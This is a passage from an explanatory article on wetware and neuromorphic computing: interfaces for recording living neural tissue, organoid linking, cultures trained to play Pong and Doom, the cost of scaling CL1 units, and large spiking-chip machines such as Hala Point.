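Light-based methods record from far more cells. Researchers add fluorescent indicators that respond either to calcium, which rises in a neuron when it fires, or directly to voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues put the record for calcium imaging at about one million cortical neurons in mice, and for voltage imaging at tens of thousands. To stimulate neurons, researchers use optogenetics. They give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that a flash makes them fire or prevents them from firing. This method can target particular cell types, whereas an electrical pulse affects any cell close enough.

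| Interface | Channels | Depth | Speed | Effect on the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional flat array | About 64 | About 0.13 mm from a contact | Fast enough for single spikes | No probe enters, but one side rests on a solid surface |
| High-density chip | 1,024 at once, from 26,400 contacts | About the same | 20,000 samples per second | About the same |
| Mesh around an organoid | 240 | The outer layer on nearly all sides | Fast enough to measure delays between regions | Holes let nutrients through, but the frame constrains growth |
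| Light | Up to a million neurons with calcium, tens of thousands with voltage | Light scatters after 0.025 to 0.2 mm | Calcium blurs rapid spikes; voltage imaging can resolve them | Needs indicators or added genes, and strong light heats tissue |

Light may well be the best way to record many cells in a flat culture or a thin slice, but it works less well in thick tissue. *Physical principles* calculates that reading every neuron in a mouse brain with multi-photon microscopy, which reaches deeper than ordinary imaging, would overheat the brain in all but very short experiments.

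### Why the surface runs out

Larger tissue creates a problem for any interface that stays on the outside. Suppose that contacts cover a sphere of radius R in a square grid with spacing p, and that the tissue contains n neurons per unit of volume. The sphere then has 4πR²/p² contacts and (4/3)πR³n neurons. Dividing the second by the first gives

neurons per contact = nRp²/3

The number of neurons per contact therefore rises in proportion to the radius. The table uses the high-density chip's spacing of 17.5 micrometres and a density of 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which is between that of adult human cortex and that of young organoids. The last column gives the share of neurons close enough to the surface for a contact to detect.

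| Radius | Contacts | Neurons | Neurons per contact | Within 0.13 mm of the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10,000 | 52,000 | 5 | 59% |
| 5 mm | 1 million | 52 million | 51 | 8% |
| 50 mm | 103 million | 52 billion | 510 | 0.8% |

The formula assumes that every neuron is within range of a contact, so it overstates how well large tissue can be recorded. At a radius of 50 millimetres, each contact has only about four neurons within the detectable depth, which current software might be able to sort. The other 506 or so neurons per contact are too deep to detect, so better sorting wouldn't help.

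It also assumes that the electronics read every contact at once. The high-density chip reads about 1 in 26, so even the smallest sphere in the table would have about 130 neurons per channel in use. It doesn't account for nutrition either. A solid shell of contacts would block the oxygen that small organoids absorb through their surface, and holes in the shell would leave less room for contacts.

Changing the shape of the tissue helps more than packing the contacts closer together. At the adult brain's rate of use, oxygen entering from both faces can supply a sheet up to about 0.35 millimetres thick. With contacts covering both faces, a sheet of that thickness would have about five neurons per contact, regardless of its width. The nutrient problem would remain, though, because the contacts would cover the faces through which oxygen has to enter.

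Putting electrodes throughout the tissue also avoids the surface limit, since their number can then grow with the volume, but their wires take up space. At 10 neurons per electrode, the tissue in the table would need 10,000 electrodes per cubic millimetre. If each had its own wire running straight to the surface, the average wire would be a quarter of the radius long. *Physical principles* assumes, as a first guess, that inserted equipment should displace no more than 1% of a living brain. Within that limit, the wires and their insulation could be about 3 micrometres across in a sphere with a radius of 0.5 millimetres, but only 0.3 micrometres across in one with a radius of 50 millimetres. Tissue that grows around its electrodes may tolerate more than 1%. Electronics inside the tissue could also combine many signals onto one wire, though they would give off heat there.

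### Seventeen petabits a second

Suppose that a builder solved the wiring problem and had one channel for each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. Spike sorting needs the shape of each spike, so the equipment might take 20,000 samples a second at 10 bits each:

86 billion × 20,000 × 10 = 1.72 × 10¹⁶ bits per second

That is about 17 petabits, or 2 petabytes, per second. At the same settings, the 1,024 channels of one high-density chip produce about 205 megabits per second, so the whole system would need 84 million such chips.

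Most of these samples contain no spike. Recording only whether each neuron fired in each millisecond takes 1,000 bits per neuron per second, which lowers the total to 86 terabits per second. If the system instead sends a 20-bit time stamp only when a neuron fires, and neurons average one spike per second, the total is 1.7 terabits per second, or one ten-thousandth of the raw rate. More active tissue would produce more data, about 7 terabits per second at an average of four spikes per second.

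When neurons share a cable, each message needs an address as well as a time stamp so the receiver can tell which neuron fired. Telling 86 billion neurons apart takes 37 bits, which would raise the total at one spike per second to about 4.9 terabits per second. Better coding could shorten the messages, but if neurons fire independently at this rate, even ideal compression needs about 11 bits per neuron per second to keep millisecond timing, or roughly 1 terabit per second in all.

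These rates are high but much more manageable than 17 petabits. However, the reduction has to happen near the electrodes, before the data reach the long cables. If the circuits there discard the waveforms, nobody can sort the spikes again with better software. The slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many neurons would also be lost, unless a separate channel recorded them.

### Fusing organoids and growing axons between them

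Joined tissues often start to fire in synchrony, but synchrony alone is a poor measure of how much information passes between them. A better test is to stimulate one piece and see whether the other responds. For computing, the response also has to vary with the signal sent.

The simplest method is to put two organoids side by side and let them fuse into an assembloid, in which cells and axons can cross the boundary. Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid* describes a version in which Kathuria and colleagues used proteins to stick tissue from several brain regions together, and the regions then began producing electrical activity as a single network. This activity is evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that one region sent useful information to another.

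*Human Nervous System‐Based Biohybrid Robot‐On‐A‐Chip with Sensing Function for Toxicity Screening* connected retinal, thalamic and cerebral organoids and a ball of motor neurons in a chain. When light shone on the retinal tissue, the motor neurons at the other end fired significantly more than without it, so a signal from outside had passed through the chain. The signal distinguished light from no light, which is one bit, and it is unclear whether the chain could carry anything more detailed.

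Fused organoids lack the long bundles of axons that connect regions in a real brain. In *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, Osaki, Duenki and colleagues (2024) grew such a bundle by placing two four-week-old organoids at opposite ends of a narrow channel. Within two weeks, axons from both met and formed a bundle, which eventually grew to 120 micrometres thick. About 30% of the neurons had an axon in the bundle. The connected pairs produced more frequent and less regular bursts of activity than fused pairs with a similar number of neurons, and signals passed between the two organoids faster.

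Osaki and colleagues then tested whether the bundle caused the synchrony. They used a light-sensitive protein to block signals in the bundle alone, and synchronised bursts fell from about 0.65 per second to zero. The bursts returned as soon as the light went off. Individual neurons produced more spikes during the block than before it, so the light had not simply shut the tissue down. This is strong evidence that the axons carried signals that coordinated the two organoids.

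The connecting axons seem to have carried mainly a rhythm. Stimulating one organoid made both follow the timing of the flashes, but the experiment did not test whether the second organoid could distinguish between different messages. Bursts often took 100 to 200 milliseconds to spread from one organoid to the other. Spikes travel along axons like these at about 0.65 millimetres per millisecond, so they would need only a few milliseconds to cross a gap of a few millimetres. Most of the delay was probably the time the second network took to build up a burst.

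*Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* later extended the method to larger and more controlled networks, using loops of up to four organoids. After the researchers stimulated the organoids in a fixed order for 12 hours, the loop's spontaneous activity repeated that order more often. This is the most promising result of its kind because the network responded to a sequence as well as a rhythm, but repeating an input is still not a useful computation.

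In *Spatially defined axonal guidance in neural organoids with micropatterned microfluidic channels*, Cisneros, Moarefian and colleagues (2026) made the connections one-way. Their channels have side branches that trap axons growing in the wrong direction. In channels 0.9 millimetres long, axons growing the right way reached the other organoid 70.4% of the time, and none got through the wrong way. Recordings from mouse organoids confirmed that spikes travelled in only one direction. A designer could use such channels to control which module sends signals to which, though the experiment didn't test whether the spikes carried any information.

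Connecting organoids by growing axons between them is slow, and the organoids have to be young. Cisneros and colleagues found that axons advanced through their channels at 11.4 micrometres an hour in the permitted direction. At that speed, axons would need about five weeks to grow one centimetre and a year to grow ten. They also found that organoids stopped sending axons into the channels as they matured. In human tissue, this change came between 30 and 45 days. A builder therefore couldn't grow organoids for two years, pick the best ones and then connect them this way.

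### Linking cultures through electronics

An electronic link detects spikes in one dish and stimulates the tissue in another, so nothing has to grow between them and the dishes can be in different incubators. Khantan's thesis gives an unusually clear measurement of how much information such a link can carry. He encoded three-bit messages as patterns of electrical stimulation, delivered them to a culture of cortical neurons, and trained a classifier to identify each message from the responses at six electrodes. The system then passed the decoded message to a second culture. He repeated the experiment with five independent sets of cultures.

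Each decoding stage identified about 70% of the messages correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight. The link therefore carried distinguishable messages, which the fused and axon-linked experiments had not shown. Errors accumulated over the four stages of a round trip, and only about 20% of messages were still correct at the end, close to the 24% expected from four independent stages at 70% each.

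The link was also extremely slow. Khantan reports a bandwidth of 0.375 bits per second, or one three-bit message every eight seconds. This figure counts bits sent, and errors reduce the information received. If errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong messages, a single stage at 70% accuracy conveys about 1.3 of the 3 bits, and a round trip at 20% conveys about 0.03.

Other groups have put artificial neurons at one end of the link. *Neuromorphic-Based Neuroprostheses for Brain Rewiring* describes BrainBow, a European project whose hardware could either connect two separated cultures in both directions or replace one of them with an electronic spiking network. Laser Focus World's *Optical stimulation connects electrical and biological neurons* reports an experiment in which an artificial network controlled an 8 by 8 pattern of light shining on a living culture. The researchers measured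 success by how closely the culture's activity correlated with the pattern. Sixty-four points of light could in principle carry much more than three bits at a time, but this correlation doesn't measure how many patterns the culture could tell apart.

The cultures needed time to recover after each burst, so faster electronics would not have sped up Khantan's link much. He suggests using richer patterns of stimulation, so that each message carries more bits. Sending separate messages through different parts of a culture might also help, as long as a burst in one part didn't spread to the others.

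## Training living cultures and keeping them running

A culture that fires when stimulated does not compute anything useful until training adapts the connections between its cells, or the software that interprets their spikes, to a task. Some of the best-known demonstrations changed both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the living tissue learned.

### Closed loops and reservoirs

In closed-loop training, software converts the state of a task into electrical pulses, reads spikes from a chosen part of the culture as an action, and updates the task. It then stimulates the culture again based on how well the action worked. In the simplest version, the rules for converting pulses and spikes stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the tissue. Choosing the feedback is the hard part. A brain signals success partly by releasing dopamine, but a dish of cortical neurons has no dopamine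 system, and nobody can adjust its synapses one by one.

Reservoir computing avoids this problem by leaving the tissue as it is. The network's state x depends on its previous state and the latest input u:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Researchers don't need to know the function f. They measure x as spike counts at the electrodes and calculate an output y = Wx, where W is a table of weights. Training changes only W, which they choose, usually by linear regression, to bring y as close as possible to the correct answers in a set of training examples.

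The tissue helps if it combines inputs in ways that a weighted sum can't, and if it briefly holds a trace of earlier inputs. To find out whether it does, researchers have to train the same readout on the raw input and compare the results. Khantan's electronic link between cultures used a trained classifier in much the same way.

### Pong in a dish

The best-documented closed-loop experiment used DishBrain, a system built mainly by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected flat cultures to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a bouncing ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They plated about 800,000 mouse cortical cells, or about a million human cells derived from stem cells, on a high-density chip.

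Eight electrodes supplied the input. The active electrode indicated the ball's vertical position, and its pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Spikes in one set of "motor" regions moved the paddle up, and spikes in another set moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the normal voltage. After another four seconds without stimulation, the ball restarted in a random direction.

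The feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory developed by co-author Karl Friston. It holds that self-organising systems act to make their input more predictable, so unpredictable stimulation should work as a punishment. Kagan and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be more ordinary, with the regular burst after a hit stabilising useful connections and the random pulses disrupting unhelpful ones.

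*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. Feedback after each miss stopped play for eight seconds, so the cultures spent roughly nine of those minutes receiving random pulses or waiting.

The main experiment compared 101 sessions with mouse cells and 138 with human cells against three controls. The controls were 80 sessions in which the chip held culture medium but no cells, 42 in which a living culture moved the paddle without receiving any input, and 38 in which random noise drove a simulated paddle. The experiment measured the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes and in the remaining fifteen. Both kinds of culture improved significantly between the two periods (t = 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells),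 and none of the controls did. Both also averaged more hits per rally than all three controls in the later period.

Dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells. These effects are respectable, but they reflect how consistently the cultures improved more than how well they played. On long rallies, those of more than three hits, the human cultures finished significantly ahead of the noise-driven paddle but not of the empty chips. They also started out worse than the empty chips, so their improvement over time overstates their final advantage.

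The reported p-values match tests that treat sessions as independent observations, although the mouse sessions came from only nine cultures and the human sessions from eleven. In the worst case, every session with the same culture would produce the same result. The sample size would then be the number of cultures, and t would fall to about 1.8 for mouse cells and 2.9 for human cells. The human result would still be significant at the 5% level, but the mouse result would not. The true t values are probably between these and the ones that assume independent sessions.

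A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the normal stimulation, others got silence after a miss, and a third group got no feedback, with the ball bouncing on after a miss. Only the first group improved significantly over time, although the silent group did better than the group with no feedback. This is the best evidence in the paper, because all the groups had living cells and received information about the ball.

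However, the groups also differed in the amount and kind of stimulation they received. A stricter control would give a culture the same pulses at times unrelated to its own hits and misses. Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions on this point tentative and suggest testing decoupled stimulation in future work. They also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

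### The argument over "sentience"

The paper's title drew more criticism than its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists.

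Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense common in work on the free energy principle. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

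The critics have the better case on the word "sentience", since few readers would guess that it required so little. The measurements still support the modest claim that feedback changed the cultures' firing for a few minutes in a way that helped them hit the ball. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre when the paper came out similarly called the results interesting and scientifically important, but described the behaviour as "simple" circuit responses.

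### Do cultures learn from less data?

Khajehnejad and colleagues, most of them from Cortical Labs, compared the Pong cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a session, and repeated the training 150 times from different random starting points. The algorithms received an image of the game, the positions of the ball and paddle, or a coarse ball position similar to the cultures' input.

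Whether the algorithms received images or ball and paddle positions, the cultures averaged more hits per rally than all three in the last fifteen minutes. But none of the algorithms had improved significantly on that measure, so the cultures were being compared with networks that had barely begun to learn. An ordinary computer can play thousands of rallies while a culture plays 70, and it can save what it has learned. The comparison is therefore relevant to tasks where experience is scarce, but it gives little evidence of how well the cultures or the algorithms could eventually play.

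### Organoids that sort voices and balance poles

Brainoware, built at Indiana University, is the best-known biological reservoir. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) placed a human brain organoid on a high-density chip and converted 240 recordings of Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses. A software readout then classified the recordings by which of eight men was speaking. Its accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of training, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

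Training a pure reservoir improves only the readout, but Cai and colleagues argued that their organoid had also changed. When they added a drug that blocks plasticity, training no longer raised accuracy, which is good evidence that the tissue contributed to the improvement. The system is still not a competitive speech recogniser, since ordinary software identifies speakers in similar recordings with well over 90% accuracy.

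In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, first released in 2024, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used closed-loop training on a classic control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They encoded the pole's angle as stimulation of a mouse organoid and used its spikes to push the cart left or right. When performance dropped, they gave selected neurons short bursts of high-frequency pulses. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose these neurons based on which bursts had helped before.

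With this adaptive coaching, the organoids reached the group's standard of proficiency in about 46% of training cycles, compared with less than 5% when the bursts went to random neurons or when there were none. The results with random bursts rule out the possibility that any extra stimulation would have worked. The software learned how to train the tissue and the tissue's responses changed, but the improvement disappeared after a rest of about 45 minutes.

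### How much of Doom did the software play?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Sean Cole, an independent programmer, built the system around the company's CL1, a commercial unit that combines a culture, an electrode chip and life support. HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play* reports that building it took him a week, compared with more than 18 months for the first Pong experiment. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said in the video that the cells played "a lot like a beginner".

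DishBrain's input code was fixed, but Cole's was trainable. Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the code and notes he published, describes the following steps:

1. An artificial neural network called the encoder receives the game's screen and the distances to nearby walls.
2. The encoder chooses which electrodes to stimulate, how strongly and how often.
3. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the resulting spikes.
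4. A second program, the decoder, converts the spike counts into a move.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the encoder to increase the reward, and the cells receive feedback stimulation.

The game and all the artificial networks ran on a separate computer. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 device "performs NO computation". The comment refers to the device's conventional electronics and does not settle what the cells did.

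Cole argues that the cells did the learning. For the video he used a linear decoder, which could only take a weighted sum of the spike counts. He reports that learning stopped when he replaced the spikes with random numbers or zeros, and that rewards kept rising after he froze the encoder. Cole wrote in his notes that an optional, more complex decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose the moves itself. Buntz emphasized this remark, but Cole says he didn't use that decoder in the video.

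Replacing the spikes doesn't settle whether the cells are learning, though. Suppose the encoder works out from the screen that the player should turn left, and has learned to stimulate electrode A when that happens. Neurons near A fire, and the decoder has learned that spikes there mean "turn left". The cells would then only be relaying the encoder's decision, as a cable would. Replacing their spikes would stop the system from working even if the cells had learned nothing.

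The frozen encoder is better evidence, but Cole's default settings let the decoder learn, and he doesn't say whether he froze it too. If he didn't, the later gains could have come from the decoder. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. This suggests the cells contributed something, but they could have done so through their short-term dynamics, without any learning.

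Buntz (2026) tested Cole's code without living cells in a second article, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*. In the larger of his two sets of runs, 27% of episodes passed a chosen score with the signal intact, compared with 7% when it was replaced with random numbers and 8% when it was replaced with zeros. Buntz took this as evidence that the decoder doesn't ignore its input, but acknowledged that it couldn't show whether neurons learn. The result is a reason for caution about the neurons, because the better scores came from a system that contained none. The results also varied widely between the 15 random starting points.

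The software interpreted the screen, chose the stimulation and translated the spikes into moves. Nobody has yet shown how much the cells added beyond passing signals along. A convincing test would freeze the encoder and decoder, then compare normal cultures with cultures given a drug that blocks plasticity, as Cai and colleagues did.

### What other laboratories have repeated

Work at several laboratories supports the general idea of putting cultured neurons in a feedback loop. Buntz traces the idea to Steve Potter's group at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by rat neurons around 1999. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida used 25,000 rat neurons to control a simulated fighter plane.

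The particular results above are less secure, because no independent group appears to have published a full repeat of the Pong, Brainoware or pole-balancing experiments. Kagan and colleagues found their Pong effect in both mouse and human cells, which is a useful internal check. Khajehnejad and colleagues worked with the same system at the same company, so their results are not independent confirmation. The Doom code is public, but Cole's notes include no data from the living cells.

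| Experiment | Tissue | What the software learned | Best evidence that the tissue changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Flat mouse or human culture | Nothing, though it rescaled the activity of the motor regions | No improvement without feedback |
| Brainoware | Human organoid | How to read the responses | A drug that blocks plasticity prevented the gain |
| Pole balancing | Mouse organoid | Which neurons to stimulate as training | Random training pulses were far less effective |
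| Doom | Flat human culture | What to stimulate and how to read the spikes | Rewards rose with the encoder frozen, by Cole's account |

### Keeping cultures in service

A culture can need months of support for a 20-minute learning session. In the DishBrain experiments, human cells took about 80 days to become active enough for testing with one method, and two to three and a half weeks with a faster one. Someone had to replace half the medium every two days. The cells also did badly in tests longer than an hour and a half, probably because the chip warmed the wells and evaporation made the medium more concentrated.

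The CL1 automates much of this work in a box that costs about $35,000, according to HotHardware. TechSpot reports that it keeps neurons alive for up to six months. After that the owner has to replace them, and the new culture will have different wiring. A decoder fitted to the old cells will probably need retraining, and anything the old cells learned is lost.

Published neuron counts for the CL1 differ. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives about 800,000, while TechSpot and Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* give about 200,000. The higher number may be left over from DishBrain, since Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* gave the same figure for that system in 2022. The lower number is better supported for the CL1 that played Doom, but the units in Singapore could hold more, so the calculations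 below use both.

Those units form the largest installation that outside operators have shown publicly. The National University of Singapore's medical school demonstrated a rack of 20 CL1s on 6 August 2026 with Cortical Labs and the data centre company DayOne (NUS Medicine, 2026). The rack contains 4 million neurons at the lower count or 16 million at the higher one, which IO+ compares to a frog's brain. TechSpot reports plans to expand to as many as 1,000 units in Singapore and to install 120 in Melbourne. Cortical Labs sells remote access to its cultures, but its home page doesn't list how many units are running.

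The Swiss company FinalSpark offers a similar service with organoids. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with 16 organoids of roughly 10,000 neurons each, and eight electrodes per organoid. Researchers can stimulate and record from the organoids over the internet at any hour. The organoids initially lasted only a few hours on the electrodes, but later ones lasted up to about 100 days. All 16 together have fewer neurons than the lower count for a single CL1.

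Cortical Labs promotes its system partly on energy use. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports the company's figures of about 25 watts per unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. IO+ explains that the rack figure includes the equipment that keeps the cells alive. Divided among 20 units, the rack figure is 40 to 50 watts each.

These figures are low for a server, but a 25-watt CL1 uses more power than an entire human brain. At the brain's average of about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron, 800,000 neurons would need less than a thousandth of a watt. Almost all of the unit's power therefore goes to the machinery around the cells, and making the neurons more efficient would save almost no power.

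Power use is also a poor measure of efficiency unless we know how much useful work the rack does. IO+ notes that nobody has published a benchmark comparing the rack with conventional servers or AI systems. The closest is the Pong comparison by Khajehnejad and colleagues, which used the older DishBrain system and did not measure energy.

### Buying 86 billion neurons

Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would require 107,500 CL1s at 800,000 neurons each, or 430,000 at 200,000 each.

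| | 800,000 neurons per unit | 200,000 neurons per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 107,500 | 430,000 |
| Power at 25 watts per unit | 2.7 megawatts | 10.8 megawatts |
| Power at 50 watts per unit | 5.4 megawatts | 21.5 megawatts |
| Purchase at $35,000 per unit | $3.8 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Replacement cultures per year | 215,000 | 860,000 |

Electricity would be a minor expense, at about $2.4 million or $9.4 million a year, assuming 25 watts per unit and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $35,000 purchase price is for a specialised laboratory instrument and would probably fall with mass production.

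Replacing the cells would be a larger recurring cost. If each culture lasted six months, staff or robots would have to replace about 590 a day in the smaller system and 2,360 in the larger one. At an assumed $1,000 per culture, including labour, this would cost $215 million or $860 million a year. If new human cultures took 80 days to mature, the operator would need to keep another 47,000 or 189,000 growing at all times. The faster method would cut that stock by at least two thirds.

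The money would buy a brain's worth of neurons, but they would be split among at least 107,500 separate cultures, and every message between cultures would have to pass through electrodes and software. If each culture could send messages at 0.375 bits per second, the rate Khantan achieved between two cultures, 107,500 of them would carry about 40 kilobits per second. Recording a whole brain's spikes would take roughly 1 terabit per second, about 25 million times as much.

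This comparison is somewhat unfair because many of a brain's signals travel only to nearby cells and could stay within one unit. But even a link a thousand times faster than Khantan's would leave the units largely isolated from one another.

Like cortical organoids, the cultures would lack a cerebellum and long-range wiring. They would also hold no record of a lifetime's experience. Each would last only six months, so the system could keep long-term memories only by storing them in software or copying them into new tissue, which nobody knows how to do.

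Cortical Labs would object that it isn't trying to build a brain. Hon Weng Chong, its chief executive, said at the Singapore launch that biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse" by learning from less data and adapting as conditions change. He named drug discovery, humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection as possible uses. Rickie Patani, who supervises the cell culture in Singapore, also wants to study how neurons learn and to speed up research on neurological disease.

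This is a fair reply to the arithmetic, although the company's researchers have sometimes had larger ambitions. In their 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues suggested that a general form of biological intelligence might arrive before artificial general intelligence. Drug testing seems the most plausible current aim, because it needs living human neurons and doesn't require them to outperform a computer. For robotics or fraud detection, a culture would have to learn more from the same small set of data than a good conventional program could, with the encoder and decoder counted as part of the system, and still retain what it had learned the next day.

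## Building neuromorphic machines with billions of neurons

Chips avoid several problems of living tissue. They need no oxygen, they work for years, and engineers can copy settings from one chip to another. The best-documented large machine, Intel's Hala Point, can hold 1.15 billion artificial neurons in a box the size of a microwave oven. But neurons take less hardware to imitate than synapses, which need memory, or spikes, which need wires to carry them. The advertised capacities of these machines are also much larger than any network known to have run on them.

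### How a spike crosses the machine

Loihi 2, the research chip inside Hala Point, is a good example of how such machines work. It has 128 small processing cores, each with its own memory, and one core can handle up to 8,192 neurons. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, describe the path of a spike in detail:

1. At each time step, the core runs a short program for every neuron. The program adds up the input that has arrived, updates the neuron's voltage and checks it against the threshold.
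2. If the neuron fires, the core looks up its destinations and sends a packet to each. The packet contains the number of the target chip, the number of the core on that chip, and an "axon index".
3. Routers pass the packet across a mesh of wires on the chip and, if necessary, over a link to another chip.
4. The receiving core uses the axon index to find a list of synapses in its own memory. Each entry holds a weight, a delay and the number of a local neuron.
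5. The core adds the weight to that neuron's input for the time step when the delay runs out.

The packet doesn't identify the neuron that fired, so it stays small, and each core stores information only about its own surroundings. But software has to work out every address before the network can run. If an engineer moves a neuron to another core, every core that sends spikes to that neuron needs new addresses.

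Cores work at their own pace within a time step, but none can start the next step until all have finished. The busiest core therefore sets the speed of the whole machine.

### Choices that shape the hardware

Loihi 2 is digital, so the same input always produces the same output. An analogue neuron is a small circuit whose voltage follows roughly the same equation as the voltage across a cell membrane. It needs few components and can run much faster than a biological neuron, but no two copies behave identically. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, uses analogue neurons. Its second-generation chip runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so it can simulate a day of learning in less than a minute and a half.

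Acceleration suits experiments on learning and development, which take a long time in biology. It is less useful for controlling a robot, because the outside world doesn't speed up. It also multiplies the traffic between chips, since a thousandfold speed-up produces a thousand times as many spikes per second. SpiNNaker, which began at the University of Manchester, is designed to run in real time instead.

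Designers also decide how much of the neuron to fix in hardware. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), Intel's first Loihi chip supported one family of neuron models with all-or-nothing spikes, while Loihi 2 lets users program their own models and attach a number to each spike. SpiNNaker is more flexible still, running its neurons as software on ARM processors, the kind found in mobile phones. This flexibility uses more energy. In IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026), Paul Detterer of the Belgian research centre imec says imec's first spiking chips were very efficient but had limited uses. Its newer designs combine specialised circuits with more flexible ones.

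The size of a neuromorphic machine depends most on where it stores its synapses. Loihi chips keep them beside the cores in SRAM, fast memory that uses little energy per access but takes up a lot of chip area. Separate DRAM chips hold far more data in the same space, but fetching a weight from them takes longer and uses more energy. A third option is to store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device that also does the multiplication, but this conductance varies between devices and can change over time.

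Chip designers can more easily advertise a large number of neurons if they restrict the synapses. IBM's TrueNorth chip reached a million neurons by limiting each one to 256 inputs, a limit that Wang and colleagues call unrealistic for modelling brains.

### What the machines can hold and what they have run

The figures below are capacities announced by the developers or owners, so they are upper limits.

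| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Known work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 watts | A test network fed with noise | At Sandia National Laboratories since early 2024 |
| SpiNNaker2 at Sandia | 175 million | No total given | No total given | Heat-flow calculations | Installed in early 2025 |
| Darwin Monkey | About 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts | Language model demonstrations, by its developers' account | Announced in August 2025; current use unclear |
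| DeepSouth | Advertised by speed | Advertised by speed | No total given | No full-scale result known | Planned for April 2024; current use unclear |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 per chip | About 131,000 per chip | No comparable total | Small accelerated networks | Research platform; no large 2026 system known |

Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and Intel compares its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain but says the machine is not intended for neuroscience modelling. The SpiNNaker2 system also has 1,152 chips, on 24 boards of 48. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* gives its capacity as 175 million neurons, or about 152,000 per chip, compared with a million for Loihi 2. The difference is partly because SpiNNaker2 uses general-purpose processors. Sandia's early work on SpiNNaker2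 uses random walks to calculate how heat spreads through a design.

*China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China, as a machine with billions of neurons that runs on household levels of power. If the developers' figures are right, it has more neurons than Hala Point but fewer synapses per neuron, around 50.

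Western Sydney University advertised DeepSouth as capable of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, a rate it compared to the human brain's. Estimates of the brain's event rate differ by a factor of 250, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds.

Hala Point's capacity is easier to check because Intel published details of a test. The test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 30 million neurons. Connecting every neuron to all those in the next layer would have required 62 billion connections, but Intel removed nine in ten, leaving about 6.2 billion. The test used less than 3% of the advertised neurons and about 5% of the advertised synapses, and its input was random noise. Intel says the machine can run all 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, but doesn't describe the network behind this claim.

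The most brain-like experiment on Loihi 2 used just 12 chips. Wang and colleagues loaded the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses joining the same pair of neurons, leaving about 15 million connections with fixed weights, and modeled each neuron as a single point. When they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, the average firing rates largely matched those from Brian 2, a conventional simulator. The main discrepancies came from a cap on weight size and a simplified way of delivering the input.

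Researchers continued to work with Loihi 2 at a small scale in 2026. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) used a single chip, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) concerns a worm with 302 neurons. Small experiments like these help researchers learn to use new hardware, but they don't show how well Hala Point would perform on a billion-neuron network.

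### From Hala Point to a human brain

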